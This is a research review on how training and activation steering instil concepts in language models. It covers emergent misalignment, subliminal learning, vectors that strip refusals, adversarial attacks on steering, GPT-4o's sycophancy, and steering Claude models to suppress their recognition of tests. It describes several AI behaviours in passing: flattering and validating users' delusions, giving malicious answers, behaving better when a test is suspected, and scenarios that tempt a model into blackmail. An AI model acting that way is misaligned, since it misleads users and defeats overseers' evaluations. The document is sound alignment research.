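| OpenAI | Reasoning, without safety training | It mostly disappeared away from the original questions |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instructions | The advantage disappeared |
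| Baines and colleagues | Demonstrations, 2% of them contrary | It mostly gave way to the rival value |

The studies mostly agree where their conditions overlap. Baines and colleagues reproduced the main finding of Li and colleagues, that training on documents can determine which of two values a model learns when the demonstrations fit both. Kutasov and colleagues did not test rewards that oppose the constitution, and they don't claim that their result would hold under such rewards.

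The studies disagree most clearly about whether the effects survive later unrelated training. Tice and colleagues' good documents still had a large effect after millions of conversations, whereas training for compassion toward animals lost its advantage after 5,000 examples. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training might explain the difference, because they started from a finished assistant. But they also trained base models on documents about compassion, and ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced those models' scores too. The amount of data seems a likelier explanation, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens and Tice and colleagues used at least 500 million. The tests also differ, since choosing the better of two stated actions is easier than raising animal welfare unprompted in a written answer.

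How worrying the charter result is depends on what real assistant training looks like. Baines and colleagues expect some conflicting data in any realistic pipeline, and they are probably right. For example, a programming exercise with faulty tests rewards cheating even if the developer's constitution includes honesty. But a real pipeline would normally also include many examples that clearly favour the intended value, and the runs with 164 conflicting examples had none. The mixture with 10% of demonstrations supporting the charter and 10% opposing it is closer to reality, though a developer would hope to do much better than an even split. An experiment with, say, 10% supporting and 0.5% opposing would be more informative about real training.

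The charter experiments are also limited because they mostly use one invented world, three families of models and a single training run for each condition. Baines and colleagues based their procedure on published methods and expect that the leading companies have better, unpublished ones. They may well be right, and Kutasov and colleagues' results come from a company with its own data, tests and training environments. The possibility of better methods is a reason to be less confident that midtraining is fragile, but it isn't evidence that midtraining is robust, because outsiders can't yet check those methods.

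## Experiments that convert one method into the other

Training a model on new documents or demonstrations changes its weights and therefore its activations. If most of the change in activations is the same for every input, training has in effect added a steering vector. An experimenter should be able to extract that vector and add it to the original model, or put a vector's effect into the weights. Researchers have tried both, with partial success.

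### The topic vector that narrow training leaves

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes a search for such a vector. The researchers ran each model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the training. At the middle layer, they averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens:

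v = mean (x after fine-tuning − x before fine-tuning)

They then added αv to the fine-tuned model at every token while it answered 20 everyday requests, using the largest α that kept the output coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a small Gemma model trained on false cake-baking advice began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". A Qwen model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks in response to the same request.

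To measure how much the vectors reveal, the researchers asked a GPT-5 agent to work out the purpose of a model's training. The agent saw replies from the steered model and a list of words that the vector made likely, and it could send five prompts to both the trained model and the original. It identified the general purpose for 91% of 33 narrowly trained models. The best agent without the vectors did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. On details, such as the false oven temperature, the agent with the vectors scored at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

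These results show that the vector contains information about the training. However, the researchers added it to the fine-tuned model, which had already learned the documents' content, so the results don't show that the vector would give an untrained model the same behaviour.

To test what the vector does during normal use, the researchers also replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along v with the original model's, leaving all other directions unchanged. Loss on the training documents rose in all three models, and loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them. The researchers therefore regard the vector as a kind of overfitting to the topic that all the documents share.

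Mixing in web pages, which reduces leakage, also weakened these traces. Adding 4,000 web pages to 40,000 synthetic documents greatly reduced the traces, and with equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, belief in the false claims fell much less than the traces did, which suggests that the vector mostly encodes the topic and that the fact is mostly stored in some other way. Llama 3.2 1B is a partial exception, since its traces disappeared with the first 4,000 web pages but its belief weakened too.

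The researchers also found little or no such trace after the broad training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. An average difference can recover what thousands of similar documents have in common, but the data used to train an assistant are much more varied.

### Emergent misalignment from a vector

A constant vector might also explain why narrow training sometimes has broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws. The models then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example that AI should enslave humans. This mostly did not happen when the training requests asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. Perhaps the training strengthened a general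 tendency towards malice, which made both the insecure code and the malicious answers more likely.

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether a vector could reproduce the effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the insecure code with LoRA, then ran the fine-tuned and original models on 6,000 of the programming requests, without the replies. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the tokens of each request, then over the requests, so that long requests did not count for more. They multiplied the resulting vector by three and added it to the original model's activations at selected layers while the model read each test prompt and wrote the start of its reply.

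The test prompts were harmful requests in 16 categories from two safety benchmarks. The score was the share of replies that a judge rated as both harmful and coherent. The original model scored close to zero, and steering raised the score in every category. In the six categories from one benchmark, StrongREJECT, the steered model scored higher than the fine-tuned model in three, the same in one and slightly lower in two. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful replies.

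The steered model's harmful replies contained less irrelevant code than the fine-tuned model's, so the vector seems to have transferred the broad change better than the narrow habit shown in the training data. A plausible reason is that all the requests were for code, so both models already represented programming and the subtraction removed much of it.

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from. Their comparison exaggerates this a little, because a steering strength of 3 triples the average change that fine-tuning made. Misalignment rose with steering strength up to a point, then fell as the output degenerated.

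A more basic problem with the test is that these benchmarks measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, whereas Betley and colleagues found malicious answers to innocent questions. A vector could do well on the benchmarks by making the model less likely to refuse, without making it malicious. Other researchers have found that even random vectors can do this, so the informative comparison is with a random vector of the same length. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) provide better evidence of a shared direction. They optimised vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, without fine-tuning a model first, and these vectors also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

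### From a trained adapter to a vector

Subtracting activations treats training as a black box. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, instead calculated a vector from the trained weight changes. They multiplied a LoRA addition by a strength s, so that each weight matrix became W + sΔW, and asked how quickly the activations h at a given layer change as s rises from zero:

h(s) ≈ h(0) + s (dh/ds at s = 0)

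The derivative depends on the prompt, so they averaged it over many prompts and used the average as the steering vector. This introduces two errors. Suppose one activation is (1 + s)² for one prompt and 3(1 + s)² for another. At full strength, s = 1, the true values are 4 and 12. The derivatives at zero are 2 and 6, so the first-order estimates are 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which are too low because they leave out the curvature. Using the average derivative of 4 for both prompts gives 5 and 7, which also brings the two estimates too close together.

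Kunda and colleagues prove that the size of the second derivatives bounds both errors. They therefore developed HeRD-Merging, a way of combining adapters that adds small corrections to keep these derivatives low.

They trained adapters for three styles on three small models, with about 10,000 examples per style. The styles were answering through an elaborate analogy, formatting everything as bullet points, and using archaic, showy language. They then tested every combination of the styles. The table shows how often a classifier detected each intended style, averaged over the models and combinations. Linear-AcT, the best of the older steering methods here, adjusts each activation so that its distribution matches the one found in texts with the style.

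| Method | Analogies | Bullet points | Archaic language | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.1% | 42.9% | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Linear-AcT | 1.1% | 45.8% | 44.1% | 30.3% |
| First-order vectors | 19.8% | 65.9% | 53.6% | 46.4% |
| Trained adapters | 74.8% | 94.4% | 70.6% | 79.9% |

The vectors kept a fair part of the adapters' effect on bullet points and language, but little of their effect on analogies. We'd expect this from a constant vector, because a bullet point is much the same in any answer but a good analogy depends on the question. The comparison also favoured the adapters, which acted at every layer while the vectors acted at only one, so the conversion itself doesn't explain the whole gap.

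Most of the average lead comes from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on which first-order vectors scored 64.7% and the best older method scored 25.4%. The scores were much closer on Gemma 4 E2B (32.0% and 31.3%) and Mistral 7B (42.5% and 39.2%). Without the HeRD corrections, first-order vectors still averaged 42.6%, so the simple derivative accounts for most of their performance.

The method starts from a trained adapter, so it doesn't save any training. Its main practical advantage is that users can add several vectors together and switch each on or off while the model runs.

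### Passing a vector on through number sequences

Training data can also transfer a steering vector into a second model's weights, even when the data seem unrelated to the concept. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any references to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too.

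Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that the student learns a vector. They measured the average change that the instruction makes to the teacher's activations, and the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's:

v_teacher = mean (x with the trait instruction − x with a neutral instruction)

v_student = mean (x after fine-tuning − x before fine-tuning)

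As training went on, the student's change aligned increasingly with v_teacher. In a control student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

The match between the directions could be a side effect, so the researchers intervened on both vectors. When they removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they steered the teacher with v_teacher instead of instructing it, the student acquired the trait from the teacher's numbers. Replacing the student's activation along v_student with the original model's value removed over half of the behaviour. Adding v_student to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning.

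The digits can carry the vector because steering with it makes the model more likely to mention owls and also slightly changes the probabilities of numbers, in ways that mean nothing to a reader. Filtering removes the mentions of owls but leaves the altered digits. The student can predict those digits better by learning the same vector, which also affects how it answers when asked for its favourite animal.

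Blank and colleagues tested two predictions of this explanation. The first is that a trait passes to the student only if steering with v_teacher can produce it. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, steering and transfer effects had a rank correlation of 0.75, and the four animals that steering could not produce did not transfer. Steering worked well for peacocks, but they transferred only after ten passes through the data instead of two. The second prediction is that transfer depends on using the same model, because another model's digits would respond to a different vector. Consistent with this, OLMo 3 7B's own vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

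The process doesn't seem to depend on what the vector means. Students trained on numbers from a teacher steered with a random vector also moved in that vector's direction, although this gave them no recognisable trait.

All of these students were trained with LoRA, mostly with rank 8. When the researchers fine-tuned every weight instead, the trait did not appear above its normal rate in any of the three models they tried. Full fine-tuning also passed on steering vectors less strongly and less consistently than LoRA. A likely reason is that full fine-tuning can fit the digits in far more ways, while a low-rank addition has to rely on a few directions that help with many examples.

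Subliminal learning also depended on the training algorithm. It appeared with Adam, the usual optimizer, but not with plain gradient descent, even when the loss fell about as low. The gradient towards v_teacher is small but consistent. A few LoRA weights have much larger gradients, which dominate the updates in plain gradient descent, whereas Adam rescales the step for each weight. Another team has reported subliminal learning with plain gradient descent after tuning its settings, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this.

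A single vector also doesn't explain the whole effect. In Qwen, adding v_student gave a weaker preference for cats than fine-tuning did, and removing it left some of the preference in place. The vector is enough to explain how meaningless data can carry a trait, but the student must have learned something else too.

### Steering during training

In subliminal learning, a steered teacher generates the data but the student trains without steering, so the student's weights have to change to reproduce the steering's effect. If an experimenter adds a vector to the student's activations during training, the weights need to change less.

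In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used steering during fine-tuning to limit unwanted traits, including malice and flattery. They first found a vector for each trait by difference in means. They then added the vector to the model's activations while fine-tuning on data that would normally instil the trait, and removed it after training.

Adding a flattery vector during training can prevent flattery afterwards because it reduces the loss that would otherwise teach the weights to flatter. Suppose a model can fit the training data best by moving its activations 1 unit towards flattery. Ordinary training would teach the weights to make the whole change. If the vector already supplies 0.8, the weights only need to learn the other 0.2, and only that 0.2 remains when the experimenter removes the vector. The rest of the data still affects the loss as before, so the model can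 learn it. An inoculation prompt, which tells a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, may work in a similar way.

The alternative is to train normally and subtract the vector afterwards. In the example, this means subtracting 1 unit at every token of every later conversation, including text where flattery was never a problem. Chen and colleagues found that both approaches reduced the traits, but strong steering after training lowered MMLU scores more than steering during training did.

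Steering during training requires the developer to anticipate the trait and have a good vector for it, so it would not protect against a bad habit that nobody looked for. And since the vector only removes the training pressure to change along one direction, a model could still learn some of the trait along a different one.

### Writing a steered habit into the weights

An experimenter can make a steering vector's effect permanent by editing the model's weights, but users often train a model further. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) made such edits to five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, then fine-tuned every weight on general data.

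Their main positive target was brevity. They computed a direction d of length 1 from two sets of prompts, one inviting long answers and one asking for very brief summaries. They did not add a constant, which would need a bias. They instead changed each matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W ← W + a d(dᵀW)

If h is the matrix's output, this edit changes it to h + a(d · h)d. With d = (1, 0) and a = 0.5, an output of (2, 3) becomes (3, 3), but (0, 3) stays the same. The edit can therefore only amplify a tendency the model already has. Setting a to 1 at every layer produced broken text in early trials, so the researchers searched for separate values of a that shortened replies while changing the model's other output as little as possible.

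They tested the models on 300 questions that invite long explanations, each followed by a request for a very brief answer, so the edit had to shorten replies that were already short. They then used two kinds of further training, supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning scored by a model of human preferences. The table gives the average reply length in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then example answers | Edited, then reinforcement learning |
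|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Average | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

All the edited models stayed brief after reinforcement learning. Unedited models that went through the same training gave answers averaging 95.9 tokens, so the training cannot account for most of the brevity. After supervised fine-tuning, the three Llama models stayed brief, while SOLAR returned to its original length. Two of the Llama models became briefer, perhaps because the example answers were short. Glass and colleagues don't report how long unedited models' answers were after supervised fine-tuning, which would show how much of the brevity still came from the edit.

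The other edit removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests. It lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. About 0.1% of the supervised examples were refusals, which may be why refusals returned more than long replies did.

When a behaviour came back, training had reversed very little of the edit. The researchers measured the size of each matrix's component along d before the edit, after it and after further training. Training undid an average of 0.4% of the edit's change to this size, and no run undid as much as 2%. For brevity after supervised fine-tuning, the highest figure was 0.1%, even though SOLAR had lost all of its brevity.

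The changes made by training were 2.9 times as large along the edited direction, d, as along random directions, but they were almost at right angles to the change that would have undone the edit. Other weights must therefore have compensated for the edit. For example, if an edit doubles a signal, a later layer can cancel the effect by halving its response, leaving the edit in place.

The low percentage is a little less surprising given that further training usually makes small changes to the weights, and many small changes across a model can alter its behaviour without reversing a large edit anywhere. Someone checking whether a steered habit survives therefore has to test the habit itself, because the edit can remain in the weights after it has stopped working. Glass and colleagues did not compare their edited models with models trained to be brief, so it is unclear whether steering or training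 makes brevity last longer. They also did not steer the models along d again to see whether d still controlled reply length.

### What a shared direction leaves unexplained

These conversions are good evidence that training and steering can use the same directions. The strongest evidence comes from the subliminal learning experiments, in which interventions on the teacher and on the student both had the expected effect. Those results would be hard to explain if the student's vector were only a by-product of training.

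But all the vectors that worked in an untrained model carried a style, a preference or a general willingness to comply with harmful requests. These can show up in almost any reply, so they suit a constant vector. None of the experiments moved a fact, such as the oven temperature for cakes, from a trained model into an untrained one. The cake vector could make a trained model write about baking, but the mixing results suggest that much of the false belief did not depend on it.

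Showing that a vector can produce a behaviour is also easier than showing that it accounts for everything training did. To find out what else training changed, researchers need to remove the vector from the trained model and test what remains. In the subliminal learning experiments, some of the effect remained after the vector was removed, even though the student model had learned little more than a favourite animal from meaningless numbers. A model trained on 40,000 documents about baking has much more to learn, including which temperatures go with which foods.

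Another reason for caution is that the adapters, the misaligned models and the subliminal students all used LoRA, and a low-rank addition is already fairly similar to a small set of vectors. Full fine-tuning failed to pass on preferences in three models, so it may depend less on a shared direction. Running the same conversion on a LoRA model and a fully fine-tuned model with equally strong behaviour would help settle whether it does.

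### Models built for steering

Steering normally relies on directions that a model happens to have learned. Two recent projects instead build the controls in during pretraining.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. It writes by filling in blocks of masked tokens instead of predicting one token at a time. The company built a library of over 33,000 concepts and used a program to label which ones appear in each passage of the pretraining text. Between the last layer and the output, the model rebuilds its activation vector as a sum:

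x = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

Each known concept has its own vector, which the model multiplies by how strongly it detects the concept. The labels train the model to detect the concepts, and the usual loss trains it to predict text from the sum. The unknown concepts capture what the labels miss. Training sometimes drops the remainder so that the model doesn't depend on it.

To steer the model, an operator adds a concept's vector to the activations, with the strength set so that no token's score rises directly by more than a chosen amount. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is better than estimating a direction afterwards because the model already uses the vector. This is true at the end of the network, where the sum is formed from these vectors. However, the operator adds the vector at earlier layers, and the sum doesn't guarantee that the same direction has the same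 meaning there.

The extra parts make up 4% of the model's weights. The company reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. This suggests that the built-in concepts don't ruin the model, but it is weak evidence of how well they steer it.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, test the steering more thoroughly. Their model, Mancelle-3B, is controlled through a separate encoder network, which processes a list of features that should or should not appear in the next stretch of text. The part of the model that writes the text can read the encoder's output but cannot change it. The features come from a sparse autoencoder and are grouped into 844 units described in ordinary language.

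During pretraining, the researchers labelled each segment of text with some of its own features, so the model could predict the text better by using the encoder. They also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text a less reliable guide to what came next. The model also learned to predict the next segment's features. In normal use, these predictions serve as its controls, and an operator steers the model by shifting them towards a chosen concept.

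The researchers took concepts from *AxBench* and attacked each steering method by adding text to the user's request. In one attack, a language model repeatedly revised the added text to make the concept disappear. A concept prompt on Qwen2.5-3B kept 26% of its original concept score, while Mancelle-3B kept 92%. In a stronger attack, they optimised four artificial tokens by gradient descent. Mancelle-3B kept 81%, while prompting and LoRA each kept about half or less. So the right input can suppress much of a LoRA addition's effect, even though a user cannot remove the addition itself.

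Mancelle-3B's advantage could have come from its training data. To check, Castillo and colleagues trained a 412-million-weight version of Mancelle and an ordinary model of nearly the same size on the same data. After the attacks, the smaller Mancelle scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for the concept, while the best method on the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. This is good evidence that the separate channel makes the steering more robust.

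Someone who can edit the activations can still weaken Mancelle's steering. Adding a vector to the residual stream weakened it about as much as it weakened the other methods. Without an attack, a version of the older Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned to follow a concept in its prompt steered more strongly than Mancelle-3B. Mancelle-3B also scored 35.0% on MMLU, compared with 38.6% for a version of Pythia fine-tuned without the steering examples. Castillo and colleagues attribute the lower ability to having repeated their data nearly ten times. They repeated it to limit the computing needed for labelling, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing as the pretraining itself.

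## Observations of deployed models

Companies sometimes instil concepts in public assistants, deliberately or by accident. Users make far more varied requests of these assistants than any researcher's test contains, so these cases are good evidence that an effect is large enough to matter in real use. They are weaker evidence about what caused the effect, because a company usually changes several things in one release, seldom publishes figures for a comparison group, and chooses which episodes to describe.

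### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature turned up. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity*) had found the feature by training three SAEs on activations from the model's middle layer. It was one of about 34 million features in the largest SAE, fewer than 300 of which were active on an average token.

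The feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Other San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly.

Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum normal value, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. The public version behaved similarly. When users asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Simon Willison, a software developer, asked for names for a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate".

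The topic came through strongly, but with heavy leakage. Anthropic acknowledged that most replies mentioned the bridge, even where it wasn't directly relevant. The strength of the clamp in the paper may explain this. If M is the feature's normal maximum, clamping the feature to 10M adds (10M − f) times its vector, where f is its unclamped activation, between 0 and M. The multiplier is therefore between 9M and 10M, whether or not the text is about the bridge. Clamping depends on the input in principle, but at this strength it is almost the same as adding a constant vector. A lower setting might have leaked less, but we can't tell how much less because Anthropic's announcement gives neither the strength of the public version nor any leakage rates.

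Anthropic contrasted the demonstration with prompting and fine-tuning, and called it "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. The change was precise in that it moved the activations along one chosen direction, but its effect on the replies was imprecise.

The feature's label is also in some doubt. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted online, points out that the median text that activates the feature is irrelevant to the bridge, according to the paper's own ratings. Templeton and colleagues expect very weak activations to mean little, and argue that the strongest ones affect behaviour most. The critique doesn't undermine the demonstration, which relied on a very strong activation, but it is a reason to doubt that turning the feature up slightly would add just a small amount of the bridge concept.

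In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues came closer to instilling a false fact. They clamped a feature that is normally active on functions that add, showed the model a function that multiplies two numbers, and asked for its output on 1 and 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum. Steering changed how the model interpreted code in the prompt by activating a concept it had already learned. The cake claim would be harder to instil, because it needs a new link between cakes and a particular temperature.

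### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that it also supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

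OpenAI did not intend to instill flattery. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Reinforcement learning uses a weighted sum of several rewards, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

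The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from the user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has three quarters of the weight, the honest reply scores higher, 0.725 to 0.675. With equal weights, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though neither reward has changed and both are reasonable things to measure.

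OpenAI's explanation is tentative. It first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and three days later it described a combination of changes that "may have played a part". Withdrawing the update removed all of the changes at once, so the drop in flattery that followed doesn't show which of them caused the problem. To find out, OpenAI could add the changes back one at a time and measure flattery after each.

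Before releasing the update, the company ran its standard evaluations of behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured flattery. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their responses with other users'. The measures included thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences between replies. If training had taught the model to win approval, we'd expect it to score well on these measures.

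Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against favourable numbers, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

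### Goblins and the "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

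The habit didn't look alarming until GPT-5.4, when the creatures became more common still. OpenAI then traced them in several steps:

1. It looked at which conversations contained the word. ChatGPT had a "Nerdy" personality, which users could select and which worked through a system prompt asking for playful language. Nerdy conversations produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Those two shares imply that a Nerdy reply contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as any other reply.
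2. It compared replies from reinforcement learning that used "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the creatures, scoring those replies higher in 76.2% of the datasets.
3. It tracked how often the words appeared as training went on, with and without the Nerdy prompt. They increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only with the prompt.
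4. It searched the example replies used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 and found many goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also turned out to be verbal tics, while most of the frogs were legitimate.

The last step suggests a feedback loop. Reinforcement learning rewards a playful reply that happens to mention a goblin, so the model writes more of them. Some of these replies then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit.

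The third step bears on whether training can act like a steering vector. For a rare event, multiplying the probability by a fixed factor is almost the same as adding a constant to the log-odds. Going from 1% to 2% adds 0.70, and going from 0.01% to 0.02% adds 0.69. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a constant vector would also add a constant to the log-odds. Training might therefore have added something like a goblin vector that acted on every conversation. But other changes to the weights could produce the same pattern, and OpenAI doesn't report looking for a vector.

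The goblin habit also appeared without the Nerdy prompt, perhaps because nothing in the rest of the training penalised it. A masked tag, by contrast, largely keeps the topic of synthetic documents from appearing when the tag is absent.

The tracing is more convincing than OpenAI's explanation of the flattery, because it connects the habit to a particular reward and follows it during training. But it isn't a controlled experiment, which would require training the same model with and without that reward. OpenAI also doesn't explain why a reward for nerdiness came to favour goblins.

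Companies choose what to publish about their models. Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026) reproduces a social media post about an instruction against goblins in the prompt for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. The post appeared a day before OpenAI's account, and the flattery also became public before the company explained it. Habits that are duller or that users don't notice may be just as common without anyone outside the company hearing about them.

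### Steering in pre-release tests

Developers also use steering to examine a model before they release it. A model that recognises a test may behave better in the test than it would with real users. To check, researchers find the features or directions associated with recognising tests, suppress them, and run the test again. Steering suits this job because it leaves the weights unchanged, whereas training the model not to recognise tests would produce a different model from the one they planned to release.

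In 2025, Anthropic suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent ideas such as fake or suspicious content. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how emails designed to trick the model into blackmail activated these features. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* covers the effects in scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave and in longer audits.

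Steering had modest effects on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that the steered model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in ordinary tests. Alternatively, the model may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt and steering has removed a useful defence.

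thezvi thinks it should not be hard to find out which is right. One way would be to measure whether the same directions are active during real attempts at misuse. A comparison with random vectors would help here too.

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model. It reports that steering against "grader awareness", the model's recognition that something will score its work, changed how Mythos 5 communicated in programming tasks. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far.

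Steering also appeared in Anthropic's plans for Fable 5, a released model. The original description included safeguards to make the model less useful for developing competing frontier models. According to the passage Willison quotes, these would work "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (the last of which includes LoRA). Users would not be able to see when the safeguards were applied, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

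Futurism reported that AI researchers objected strongly. Within two days of the release, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguards with a switch to an older Opus model, and it tells users of its apps when this happens. The original wording doesn't establish which of the three methods was in use or how well any of them worked, but it shows that a company can consider steering practical enough for a public product, and that users may have no way to tell a steered answer from a poor one.

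### Detecting and undoing the changes

| Case | How people noticed | Quick remedy | Longer-term remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Anthropic chose the concept | Stop clamping the feature | None needed |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Some testers' unease, then users' complaints | Change the system prompt | Restore the previous model |
| Goblins | Complaints from users and staff, then word counts | Withdraw the Nerdy personality; add a prompt against goblins in Codex | Remove the reward and filter the training data |

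Anthropic could end Claude's obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge immediately because steering had left the original weights unchanged. GPT-4o's flattery had arrived in one update and the previous model was still available, so OpenAI could undo it within days. Restoring that model also meant losing any improvements the update had made.

The goblins were harder to remove because they had built up over several models. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5, which never had that personality, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex.

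Such an instruction hides the habit without removing it from the weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want the goblin references back. For later models, the company removed the reward and filtered out training data containing the creature words. Its account has no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes, and such figures would be the best test of whether the changes worked.
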